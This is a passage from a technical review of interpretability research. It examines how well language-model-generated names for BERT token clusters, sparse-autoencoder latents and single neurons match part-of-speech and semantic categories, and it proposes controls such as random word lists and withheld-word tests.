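A free-text name can be as specific as the cluster, but it may not be. Mousi and colleagues list the names for four groups of clusters from a version of BERT tuned for part-of-speech tagging. ChatGPT called 14 of the 17 number clusters "Numerical data", "List of numbers" or something equivalent, which adds nothing to Penn's single tag for numbers. The other three were prices or sums of money. ChatGPT called ten of the 13 noun clusters simply "Nouns".

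The language model did better with adverbs, where it distinguished time, frequency, degree and probability, which the Penn Treebank tags do not. But five of the 17 adverb clusters have nearly identical names, such as "Adverbs of degree/intensity" and "Adverbs describing degree or intensity". Mousi and colleagues take the adverb clusters as evidence of a highly detailed hierarchy in BERT. The clusters are separate, but we can't tell from the names how those five differ.

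The human labels had the same problem, with four clusters called "adverb ending in -ly". One likely reason is that both people and ChatGPT label one cluster at a time. Researchers could instead show the model two neighbouring clusters and ask how they differ.

### Names for clusters that people found meaningless

Mousi and colleagues report that ChatGPT accurately labelled 21 of the 26 clusters in which the original annotators had found no meaning.

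The new study may have left out some of the meaningless clusters. It has 26 among 269 clusters, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had reported 36 among 279. Both counts leave 243 meaningful clusters, so the ten missing ones were probably all meaningless. If ChatGPT had failed on all ten, its success rate would be 58% instead of 81%.

One explanation for the 21 names is that ChatGPT draws on wider knowledge than three annotators have. Mousi and colleagues show three of the clusters, which ChatGPT called "US State Abbreviations", "Motorsport Terminology" and "Education-related terms". Someone who doesn't follow motor racing could easily miss what a list of its terms has in common, yet recognise the name as right on seeing it. Someone outside the United States could have the same experience with the state abbreviations.

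The other explanation is that ChatGPT gave plausible-sounding names to loose mixtures of words. The prompt includes no option to leave a cluster unlabelled. A name as broad as "Education-related terms" fits many such mixtures, and people who read it may notice the words that fit and overlook the rest. Each explanation could be right for some of the clusters.

Random word lists would help to separate the two. For each of the 26 clusters, one could draw a random list of words from the same layer, matched for number, frequency and part of speech, and ask ChatGPT to name it. Annotators would then judge all the names without knowing which came from real clusters. If they accepted the names of random lists nearly as often, the 21 successes would mean little. Mousi and colleagues report no such control. One could also test ChatGPT's names for clusters from an untrained network.

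That test evaluates the method as a whole. To check a single name, one can withhold ten of the cluster's words from ChatGPT when it names the cluster. Someone else then gets the name and a list of 20 words, the ten withheld ones and ten from the nearest other cluster, and picks the ten that belong. Someone guessing at random would get five right on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. With the name "US State Abbreviations", nearly anyone would find all ten. If the cluster is a set of leftovers, its name should not help much, because the withheld words have no special connection with the ones ChatGPT was given.

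The ten other words should come from a nearby cluster because random words would make the task too easy. For instance, the name "sports terms" would distinguish motor racing words from cookery words, but not from football words.

High probing accuracy does not show that a cluster's name is right. Mousi and colleagues trained probes to recognise the tokens of 17 named clusters, such as "Spanish Male Names", and report accuracies of 81% to 100% in ALBERT and XLNet. This suggests that other models also separate these tokens from the rest. But the probes are trained on the cluster's tokens and never use its name, so a wrong name would give the same accuracy.

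### Asking people to find a name themselves

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take more seriously the risk that an incoherent group will get a fluent name. They built Atlas, a library of over 33,000 named concepts, to train a language model whose predictions pass through those concepts. They clustered short descriptions of text rather than a network's activations, so the library is not evidence about what an ordinary model groups together. But the naming step is much the same, and they tested it more strictly.

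A language model from Mistral wrote short tags, such as "missing pet incident", for 44 million passages of text. K-means then sorted about 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. Before naming a cluster, the model rated the coherence of three samples of its tags from 1 to 10. The sample closest to the centre had to score at least 9, a random sample at least 8, and the sample farthest from the centre at least 7. About 17,000 clusters, or 21%, failed and got no name. The model named the others using 50 to 100 tags from each, and the team then merged near-duplicates.

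This filter removes many incoherent clusters, but the same model wrote the tags, judged the clusters and named them. If the model finds a connection where people would find none, the filter will not catch the error. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a two-phase study with human annotators.

For each concept *c*, they made a list of typical words by comparing how common a word *w* is in passages about the concept with how common it is overall:

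lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

A word with a probability of 2% in those passages and 0.1% overall has a lift of 20. In the first phase, nine people received such lists for 100 concepts, without suggested names. They wrote their own names and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words recognisable as a concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%. So even after the filter, many of the lists had no obvious common theme.

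In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted each list. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated their own.

| Source of the name | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject hierarchy | 2.08 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 |

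The language model's names received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the names that people wrote. This is better evidence than the comparison with ChatGPT, because the raters were blind and some of the names they saw were wrong. The people who wrote names had the advantage of working from the same lists as the raters, while the model worked from the tags. However, the tags may have given the model a clearer idea of the concept.

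The ratings for the wrong names show how lenient these judgements are. A name that belonged to a different concept scored within 1.3 points of the correct one, so fluent wording on roughly the right subject raises the rating considerably. Without the wrong names for comparison, a mean of 3.98 would have been hard to interpret.

The study needs only lists of words and names, so researchers could repeat it with token clusters. The first phase would be particularly useful for the 26 clusters that people found meaningless.

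### Letting the model decline

A simpler safeguard is to let the model decline to give a name. Shin and Kim (2026) did this for latents in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of a search model, which represents each sentence as a single vector. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the sentences that most activated each selected latent and told it to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences had no strong connection.

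Shin and Kim write that GPT-4o-mini found coherent labels for "the majority" of these latents, but they don't give the share or compare the answers with human judgements. It is therefore unclear whether the model declined to label a latent when it should have.

The examples suggest that the labelling still favours meaning. One latent responds to sentences about a translation program called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont. GPT-4o-mini named it "Rosetta & Rose Entities" and classified it as a specific entity, although the two names share little except their first letters. Another latent responds to a football club, a ship and a Greek hero, which share the name Ajax but no coherent meaning. The prompt asks for a semantic, syntactic or pragmatic connection and doesn't mention spelling, so whether a group counts as unlabelable depends on which kinds of connection the prompt allows.

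*Beyond Linear Concepts* sets aside many doubtful cases during clustering, before any naming. It looks for regions where vectors are densely packed, which may be curved or irregular, and leaves the tokens outside them unassigned. The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster is only 45%.

A Mistral model then names each cluster in two to six words. It receives up to 20 frequent tokens, the beginnings of four sentences, and the next words that the network predicts. The paper treats the names as hypotheses for a reader to inspect and keeps them out of the measures it uses to find clusters and compare models, so a wrong name cannot affect those results. It does use the names in its discussion, for example when it takes a mismatch between "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols" as a sign that the algorithm paired two clusters that don't correspond.

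### Choosing from a few broad classes

To count kinds of cluster, *Beyond Linear Concepts* uses the separate prompt described earlier, with the options semantic, syntactic, mixed and unclear. The Mistral model does not receive the cluster's name, the network's identity or the layer. This matters because the naming prompt does mention the layer and asks for more weight on the predicted words in later layers. Any trend in the names from layer to layer could come from that instruction. These are the results over all layers:

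| Network | Clusters | Semantic | Syntactic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9,398 | 45.7% | 45.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11,496 | 39.8% | 53.2% | 7.0% |

ChatGPT had described very few clusters by their form, but about half of the clusters here are syntactic. The prompt's broad definition of "syntactic" probably explains part of the change, but the clusters also differ, since these include function words, punctuation and pieces of words.

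The three classes add up to 99.9% and 100%, so the model almost never chose "unclear". The dense regions may be that coherent, or the model may rarely choose "unclear" even when it should. Mixing a few hundred random groups of tokens in with the real clusters would show which is the case.

The best figures on human disagreement with such choices come from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. They sorted latents from GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into types before comparing them with recordings of brain activity. GPT-4 labelled each latent semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other, where "prediction" means that the latent's activation follows the model's uncertainty about the next word. Two graduate students then checked 500 latents per layer, 100 from each class.

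Overall disagreement was 14%, with a kappa of 0.81. Both figures probably compare GPT-4 with the students, because 86% agreement on five equally common classes would give a similar kappa, (0.86 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.83. The students moved 11% of the latents that GPT-4 had labelled semantic into another class.

Agreement was lowest for "other", which includes uninterpretable latents (kappa 0.58, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the rest), so the decision that a group has no meaning is the least reliable. If the Mistral model makes errors at a similar rate, the near-tie between semantic and syntactic clusters in Llama could easily be a modest lead for either. The 13-point gap in Qwen is less likely to disappear.

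### How to score a free-text name

With a fixed category list, anyone who has the clusters and the tags can recompute the match rate and compare it across layers, models and papers. The taggers' accuracy is also known. Free-text names have none of these advantages by default. "List of numerical values", "Numerical data" and "Numeric Data" count as three different names until someone merges them, and a newer version of ChatGPT might use other words. This makes it hard to state a free-text equivalent of "13% of clusters match a Penn tag".

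We can still calculate the purity of a free-text name by showing a judge each word in its sentence and asking whether the name applies. The invented cluster from earlier, with 16 countries and four adjectives such as "French", lost every fixed label except title case. A language model might call it "countries and nationalities", which applies to all 20 words.

But "words from news articles" also applies to all 20. Purity alone rewards vague names, so the judge should apply each name to words from neighbouring clusters too. One possible score is the difference between the two shares:

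score = (share of members that fit) − (share of neighbouring words that fit).

If the neighbouring clusters contain cities and companies, "countries and nationalities" scores close to 1 and "words from news articles" scores 0. "Actions/Events in News Articles" would score close to 0 if the neighbours contain other verbs.

In the most widely used automatic evaluation in Feldhus and Kopf's survey, a second language model receives a text and a description of a neuron or latent, and predicts how strongly that neuron or latent responds to each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to score descriptions of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more. Clusters are easier to score this way because a token is either in the cluster or not.

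Feldhus and Kopf point out that a name may score highly because the second model is skilled at spotting patterns, rather than because the name describes the cluster well. Testing wrong names alongside the proposed one, as Madsen and colleagues did with human raters, reduces this problem. If the second model can find the right words with any name on roughly the right subject, the wrong names will also score well.

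Another method in the survey measures how similar two descriptions are in meaning. It could help merge names such as "Numerical data" and "Numeric Data", but two similar names can both be wrong.

### Combining the two

Mousi and colleagues tried to get fixed categories from ChatGPT with two extra prompts. One asks for a string of letters that the words in a cluster share, and the other asks for a shared Penn tag. ChatGPT should answer "NA" if there is none. The first prompt corrected every error among clusters with a common spelling. ChatGPT had called one of these "Superlative and ordinal adjectives", although most of its words end in "-based". The second prompt changed the label "Surnames with 'Mc' prefix" to "proper noun", which is more accurate because some of the names don't begin with "Mc", but less informative than "Irish names", which Mousi and colleagues would also have accepted.

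They tried these prompts on clusters they already knew shared a spelling or a part of speech, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT would correctly answer "NA" for other clusters. There is also little reason to use a language model for these properties, since a short program can count word endings exactly and a tagger can assign parts of speech with a known error rate.

It would make more sense to run the matching rule first and give its results to the language model, along with the words and some sentences. The model would then only have to identify what else the words share. For the verbs in the third person singular, it might add "verbs of speaking", or nothing. This could also produce labels that require two properties at once, such as "names of East Asian people at the start of a sentence", which merged tags cannot express. Like human annotators, the model may simply repeat the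 label it is given, so the added part needs its own test on withheld words.

Fixed categories can also be applied after the names are written. Madsen and colleagues assigned their names to the Library of Congress Classification, a subject hierarchy that libraries use to arrange books. The 33,732 concepts fall under about 2,600 of its 6,517 headings, or roughly 13 per heading, and 38% of them belong to science. Doing the same with clusters would keep the detailed names and let researchers compare how many clusters in two models concern medicine or sport. However, a subject hierarchy has no suitable place for a cluster of past-tense verbs, so the Penn tags would still have to supply that part of the label.

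## Do single neurons or sparse-autoencoder features match categories better than clusters?

Clustering puts each token in exactly one group, so grouping words by topic can separate words that share a tense. Neurons and latents don't have this limit, because one token can activate many of them at once. In the invented two-neuron layer described earlier, no number of clusters gave exactly one cluster per tense, but the first neuron alone separated past from present. If real networks had a unit like that for every category, researchers could skip clustering and match units to tags directly.

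Purity and coverage can also be computed for single units. A unit's purity for a label is the share of its activating tokens that have the label, and its coverage is the share of tokens with the label that activate it. These measures work well for sparse-autoencoder latents because each latent is zero for nearly every token. A neuron in BERT has a nonzero value for virtually every token, so no natural threshold separates active from inactive. Researchers instead rank neurons by how closely their values follow the label.

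### Ranking neurons for a category

The simplest ranking compares averages. For each neuron *h*, one takes its mean activation on tokens with the label and subtracts its mean on all other tokens:

s_h = (mean of y_h over tokens with the label) − (mean of y_h over the rest).

A neuron that averages 2.0 on plural nouns and 0.5 elsewhere scores 1.5, while one that averages 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.1. Dividing this score by the usual spread of the neuron's activations keeps neurons with large activations from ranking high automatically. Each neuron is scored separately, so if five neurons respond to plural nouns in the same way, all five rank high, although one would be enough.

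The alternative is to train a linear probe on all the neurons together and rank them by their weights, β:

P(label) = σ(b + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + … + β_H y_H),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers usually add a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. With five similar neurons, the probe may then use one and drop the other four, so a weight of zero doesn't mean that a neuron is unrelated to the category.

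Dalvi and colleagues used a probe-based ranking, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, to find the smallest set of BERT neurons sufficient to recognise a category. They needed 74 neurons for the semantic tag "person" but only 19 for one of their own finer labels, "Muslim names". They suggest that fine labels help researchers find specialised neurons.

They call the experiment preliminary, and the two numbers are hard to compare. For "person" they used hand-labelled sentences. For the names they used 2,748 tokens from BERT ConceptNet and an equal number of other tokens. That dataset contains only tokens that a linear classifier had assigned with high confidence, so the names were easy to classify, and any category selected this way would probably need fewer neurons. Even so, the narrow category took 19 neurons rather than one. Repeating the "person" test on names from the same dataset would show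 how much of the difference between the two numbers remains.

### What a latent is

The network's designers fix the number of neurons in a layer, so a network with more properties to represent than neurons has to combine them somehow. A sparse autoencoder gives the same vectors many more units to spread over. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe a common type, which rebuilds a vector *x* in two steps:

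z = TopK( f( E(x − b) ) ), x̂ = D z.

The encoder E gives every latent a score, the function *f* shrinks negative scores, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of D. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂.

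Sparse-autoencoder training does not use categories such as noun or verb, so a latent for plural nouns will form only if it helps to reconstruct many vectors with few active units.

### Seventeen tags and 131,072 latents

Bondielli and colleagues tested whether parts of speech have dedicated latents in layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, near the model's output. They used GUM, a 252,284-token English corpus covering genres such as academic writing, news and social media. GUM has reference tags for all 17 Universal Dependencies parts of speech, so the results don't depend on an automatic tagger. Of the 131,072 latents, 130,246 fired at least once on this text.

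For each tag, they trained a probe to separate its tokens from all the others. Despite a penalty that favours zero weights, the noun probe still used 10,043 latents and the probe for coordinating conjunctions 645. To find the most important ones, Bondielli and colleagues ranked the latents with positive weights from highest to lowest and counted how many they needed to cover the tag:

Cov_c(k) = (tokens tagged *c* on which at least one of the top *k* latents fires) / (all tokens tagged *c*).

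The group for a tag is the smallest set of top latents whose coverage reaches 95%.

Suppose a text has ten determiners: "the" six times, "a" three times and "this" once. The top latent fires only on "the", the second only on "a" and the third only on "this". Coverage is then 60% with one latent, 90% with two and 100% with three, so the group has three members, but none of them represents determiners in general. The rule also ignores all other words, so coverage would be the same if the first latent fired on every noun as well.

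The table gives the size of each group, in most cases calculated from percentages in the paper's appendix. The last two columns are for held-out text, and the final one is a new calculation, explained below.

| Tag | Latents in the group | Tokens on which the group fires | Groups firing per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 81 | 94% | 3.1 |
| Adverb | 72 | 96% | 4.4 |
| Interjection | 38 | 92% | 9.9 |
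| Noun | 34 | 95% | 2.8 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 97% | 3.6 |
| Verb | 52 | 95% | 3.1 |
| Adposition | 16 | 98% | 2.8 |
| Auxiliary | 28 | 95% | 3.2 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 98% | 3.7 |
| Determiner | 11 | 98% | 2.8 |
| Numeral | 12 | 99% | 2.9 |
| Particle | 8 | 99% | 3.1 |
| Pronoun | 20 | 97% | 4.3 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 17 | 98% | 4.4 |
| Punctuation | 7 | 95% | 2.8 |
| Symbol | 26 | 89% | 3.0 |
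| Other (X) | 82 | 73% | 6.0 |

Together the groups contain 498 different latents, and 12% of these belong to more than one group. Except for the groups for a few rare tags, they fire almost as reliably on new text as on the text used to select them.

### Why closed classes need few latents

Closed classes (adpositions to subordinating conjunctions in the table) need 14 or 15 latents on average, and open classes (adjectives to verbs) need 56. Bondielli and colleagues warn against taking this difference to mean that the model represents closed classes more neatly. English has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, so a few latents that each respond to one word can cover the whole class, as in the determiner example.

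Their other results support the warning, because they suggest that the latents respond at least partly to particular word forms. The share of active determiner latents is constant across test sentences that all use "the", and varies only when the set also includes sentences with "a" or no article. The auxiliary latents show one peak for "have" and another for "had".

Nouns fit this explanation less well. They probably have the largest vocabulary of any tag, but they need only 34 latents, fewer than adjectives, adverbs, verbs, proper nouns or interjections. Those 34 latents cover about 28,000 noun tokens, an average of more than 800 each, so most of them must respond to many different words. They may respond to nouns in general, or they may fire on many other words too.

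For a few tags, one latent has a much higher weight than the rest. The top latent for determiners has a weight of about 5.5, compared with 0.8 for adjectives. These dominant latents are the best candidates for matching a whole category. But a weight also depends on how strongly a latent usually fires, and it doesn't measure the latent's purity or coverage.

### How selective are the groups?

To measure overlap, Bondielli and colleagues calculated M(c, c′), the share of tokens tagged *c* on which the group for tag c′ fires. From this they derived a distinctiveness score:

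D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′), summed over all 17 tags c′.

The denominator is the average number of groups that fire on a token tagged *c*. For nouns, it is 0.949/0.336, or about 2.8, so a typical noun activates its own group and almost two others. About ten of the 17 groups fire on an interjection. The mean score over all tags is 0.27. It would be 1/17, or about 0.06, if every group fired equally often on every token.

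The score for a tag is calculated only from tokens with that tag, so a score of 1 means that no other group fires on them. The paper incorrectly explains it as meaning that a group fires only on its own tag. The adjective group could fire on half of all nouns, for example, and this would lower the score for nouns but not the score for adjectives.

Latents for verbs also fire on nouns with the same form, as in "to drink" and "the drink". Latents for subordinating conjunctions also fire on prepositions, because English uses words like "after" and "since" as both. The Penn tagset gives these two classes a single tag, so these latents fit it better than Universal Dependencies, which separates them.

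Bondielli and colleagues also describe closed classes as more selective, but the scores hardly support this. The average score is 0.30 for closed classes and 0.25 for open ones, and most of the difference comes from interjections. In their appendix, they note no clear trend by class.

The groups look even less selective on a set of short artificial sentences, such as "There is a dog", "I see the loyal dog" and "I walk", built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs. Bondielli and colleagues counted each group that fired on a token as a prediction of that group's tag. Recall was 0.937, so the correct group nearly always fired. Precision was 0.192, so about four in five predictions were wrong, and roughly five groups fired on each token.

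Some latents respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. In "I saw the cute cat", they fire on "I", which makes them look like pronoun latents. When the team put "1." in front of the sentence, they fired on the number instead. BERT's clusters of sentence-initial words similarly mix position with word class.

A cluster that passes the 90% rule is nearly pure but usually contains only a small part of its category. These groups of latents, by contrast, cover nearly the whole category but also fire on many other words. This is partly because the latents were selected only for coverage. A stricter test could also require each latent to have 90% purity, and then measure how much of each tag the remaining latents cover.

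Combining the groups gives much better results. A classifier that uses the strengths of all 498 latents tags 87% of tokens correctly in cross-validation, where each token is tested by a classifier trained without it. The paper also reports 89%, but its tag-by-tag results appear to come from the training text, since they cover 177,410 tokens, about 70% of the corpus.

### What the controls rule out

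Bondielli and colleagues compared their probe with several alternatives. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the 17 tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Neurons, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Stored word vectors, before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, with a random tag for each word type | 0.54 | 0.42 |
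| Random latents instead of the selected ones | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The text gives a macro F1 of 0.97 for the SAE probe, but this must be a misprint, probably with the two digits swapped. The probe's reported lead of 34 to 37 points over the random tags gives an F1 of about 0.79.

The random tags test whether the probe simply memorises words. Every token of "the" might get the tag "verb" and every token of "dog" the tag "symbol". The probe can learn such pairs only by recognising individual words, yet it still got 54% of tokens right. A few hundred common words make up a large part of any text, so a probe that memorises them can tag many tokens correctly. Bondielli and colleagues call the 54% score "not negligible" but conclude from the remaining gap that word identity plays a minor role.

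That conclusion is doubtful because the stored word vectors, which ignore the sentence, give exactly the same accuracy as the latents. The test with random tags rules out rote memorisation as the full explanation, but the latents may still mostly reflect each word's usual part of speech, which a stored vector can also contain. Testing only words that occur with two tags would show whether the latents also reflect how a word is used in the sentence, because the usual tag would often be wrong for those words.

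The neurons of layer 30 do four points better than the latents, so the SAE seems to lose some information about parts of speech. Bondielli and colleagues value the SAE because it narrows the part-of-speech information down to a few hundred units, about an eighth as many as the layer's 4,096 neurons. They don't claim that latents make better probes.

Replacing the selected latents with random ones lowers accuracy to 24%, and replacing half of them lowers it to 69%. The selected latents clearly matter, but random latents are a weak baseline. Most latents fire on very few tokens, so a random set often gives the classifier no useful information. Random latents that fire as often as the selected ones would be a stronger baseline.

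The number of latents needed changes little with depth, from 530 in layer 2 to 501 in layer 15 and 498 in layer 30. Distinctiveness more than doubles between layers 2 and 15, from 0.15 to 0.32, although Bondielli and colleagues describe both measures as stable. Nouns need only 12 latents in layer 2, compared with 34 in layer 30. A small group is not evidence of a clean match, because a few latents that fire on many kinds of word can reach 95% coverage.

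All of this comes from one model and one SAE. Another SAE, trained on the same layer, could divide the tags differently.

### Latents that split or absorb a category

SAEs have two known problems that make it harder to match a category to one latent. The first is splitting. Muchane and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Chanin and colleagues, explain that a larger SAE often replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, latents for corgis and greyhounds might replace a latent for dogs. If a latent for proper nouns split into latents for surnames, cities and companies, each would still be pure but would cover only part of the tag. Clusters have the same problem when Ward's method divides a common category among many of them.

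The second is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose an SAE has one latent for plural nouns and one for anything to do with students. Reconstructing the vector of "students" then uses two of the *k* latents that may be active. A single latent for the word "students", with a direction that combines both properties, uses only one and frees the other to represent something else. Training may therefore produce such a latent, and the plural latent then stays inactive on "students". The plural latent would look like a latent for plural nouns with arbitrary exceptions.

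Absorption lowers a latent's coverage but not its purity. Researchers who read only the texts that most activate the latent will not notice the drop, because the missed words never appear in those texts. A tagged corpus reveals them because it lists every plural noun on which the latent should have fired.

The standard test for absorption uses the first letter of a word, a category that needs no tagger. Researchers train a probe to recognise words that begin with a certain letter and check how much of the probe's signal a single latent accounts for. Muchane and colleagues found that absorption increases with the size of an ordinary SAE. They tested only spelling, so the rate for parts of speech could differ.

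Both tendencies may help explain why Bondielli and colleagues needed dozens of latents for adjectives or verbs. They tested only one SAE size, so they could not separate splitting from real variety within a tag. Comparing SAEs of several sizes on the same layer would help. If the number of latents for adjectives grows with the size of the SAE, the count of 81 mainly reflects the size they chose.

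### Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder

Muchane and colleagues tried to reduce splitting by giving the SAE two levels. Each general latent has its own small set of sublatents, for example 16, and a sublatent can fire only if its parent does. At most one sublatent fires for each active parent. The rebuilt vector is

x̂ = Σ (z_j d_j + u_j), summed over the active parents *j*,

where z_j d_j is the parent's contribution and u_j is the correction from its sublatent. The vector for "corgi", for instance, would be a general dog direction plus a smaller adjustment for the breed. This design follows earlier work on how language models represent hierarchies of concepts.

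They trained these SAEs on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. Compared with ordinary SAEs, absorption rose more slowly as the SAEs got larger, and the rebuilt vectors were closer to the originals.

The two-level SAE also duplicated fewer latents across languages. An ordinary SAE may have one latent for a French full stop and another for an English one, which would split a tag like "punctuation" by language. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. On average, English and French shared 3.1 of the eight in the ordinary SAE and 3.8 in the two-level one. For English and German, the figures were 2.5 and 3.3. The gains were modest, and more than half of the strongest latents still differed.

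WordNet is an obvious standard for testing such a hierarchy. For each parent and sublatent, one could look up the words that activate them and check whether the sublatent's words belong to a subcategory of the parent's. The share of pairs that pass would be informative only when compared with the share for randomly paired latents. Muchane and colleagues instead support their hierarchy with examples, including several hundred in a notebook.

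The examples suggest that many pairs of latents and sublatents would not match WordNet's main hierarchy, which groups words by kind. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has one for Stanford. WordNet would put most of these words elsewhere, since divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area.

The architecture also gives every sublatent a parent, whatever the network represents, so the evidence for a hierarchy is whether the pairs make sense. The closest example to a grammatical category is a latent for question words, with sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". The Penn tagset tags "who" as a pronoun and "where" as an adverb, and has no tag for question words as a whole.

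### Grouping latents without labels

Bondielli and colleagues started from the tags and searched for latents. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead grouped the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B by their directions, without any labels, and then tried to name what each group represents.

He looked for groups of latents whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Each corner would stand for one option, such as first, second or third person, and points between the corners would stand for uncertainty among the options. He selected 13 groups of 4 to 26 latents. A language model named their corners from example texts, and many of the names refer to grammatical categories. One group has corners for function words, content nouns and predicates, and another appears to represent grammatical person.

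A triangle can also arise when separate latents respond to neighbouring kinds of text. Levinson therefore checked whether a token's position in the shape predicts the model's next word better than any single latent in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed for at least some tokens, while none of three random groups did. The caption of his results table mentions a random group that passed, but the table shows none.

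Three random groups are too few for a reliable comparison. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was real, and five of the 16 groups passed, all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time.

The test results also give little support to the grammatical names. The group for grammatical person passed only near the corners, and a second language model could hardly recognise texts from its "second person" corner. Of the two groups that passed everywhere, one has a low-confidence name. Levinson also reports that the coherence of the names did little to distinguish real groups from random ones. His groups are useful candidates, but tagging the texts for person or word class would be a much better check of the names.

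### Does each neuron already have one job?

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, argued that it was largely wrong. He published the essay on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

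Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the main figures. Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" do a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots. The poles are apparently the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, which he counts separately. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters and promises details in a companion paper.

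He thinks many neurons are confusing because their meaning branches out during training. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

His best-known example comes from an image model, in which a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-like shapes, although researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is good evidence for the new description, which correctly covers objects unrelated to cats or cars.

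Hindustan Times also reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. These percentages measure different things. A post on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, explains that the 1.7% figure counts 5,203 neurons for which a short description by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activation. That is a correlation of about 0.7 on the automatic scoring method described earlier. A neuron can have one main meaning and still score well below that, for instance if its offshoots account for much of its activity. The newsletter likewise warns against reading the two results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

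Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, but Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said it was "not a significant update to the big picture". IBTimes UK reports that he finds the definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several examples still mix meanings. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Even the largely hopeful essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* says Cammarata may be right about the finding but wrong about its importance.

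Nanda's objection about definitions matters most for matching neurons to categories. A person who looks long enough may find a common theme in almost any set of examples, and the names that language models give to clusters have the same problem. The audit would be more convincing if someone else could use each neuron's description to predict which new texts activate it, and if descriptions of other neurons gave clearly worse predictions.

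Even if the 90% figure is correct, a neuron's job need not correspond to a linguistic category. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, and says neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common. The words that activate this neuron could be nouns, verbs or adjectives, and neither WordNet nor LIWC has a category for them. The "iy" neuron would match a shared string of letters at first, but not once it also responds to "do it yourself".

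A category can also be spread over many neurons that each respond to only one part of it. If separate neurons responded to verbs of cooking, travel and speech, each would be easy to describe, but none would match "verb" as a whole. Each could still pass a purity test for the verb tag, as small clusters do. A figure comparable to the match rates for clusters would require tagging the tokens that activate each neuron pole in Qwen3-32B and counting how many poles reach 90% purity for some tag.

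## Could the matches arise by chance or from word identity alone?

A cluster can pass the 90% rule for reasons that have little to do with how the network represents grammar or meaning. It may be so small that its words share a tag by luck, or it may consist of a few words repeated many times. The tagger's errors may match the network's grouping, and some groupings may exist only in news text. Researchers can test for each possibility with a suitable control, but the 2022 papers report few such tests.

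### Small clusters

When choosing the number of clusters, Sajjad and colleagues warned that very small clusters give "high but wrong alignment scores". The label "adjective" is correct for both words in their cluster of "good" and "great", but any two words have a fair chance of sharing a tag, so this match is very weak evidence that the network groups adjectives.

Suppose a tag covers a share *p* of all word types, and a cluster contains *n* types drawn at random. All of them carry the tag with probability pⁿ. If the tag covers 30% of types, two random types both have it with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and five with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. From ten types upwards, the 90% rule allows exceptions, so the probability of a match becomes

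P(match) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k from 0.9n to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k types out of n.

| Word types in the cluster | Tag covers 30% of types | Tag covers 60% of types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 7.8% |
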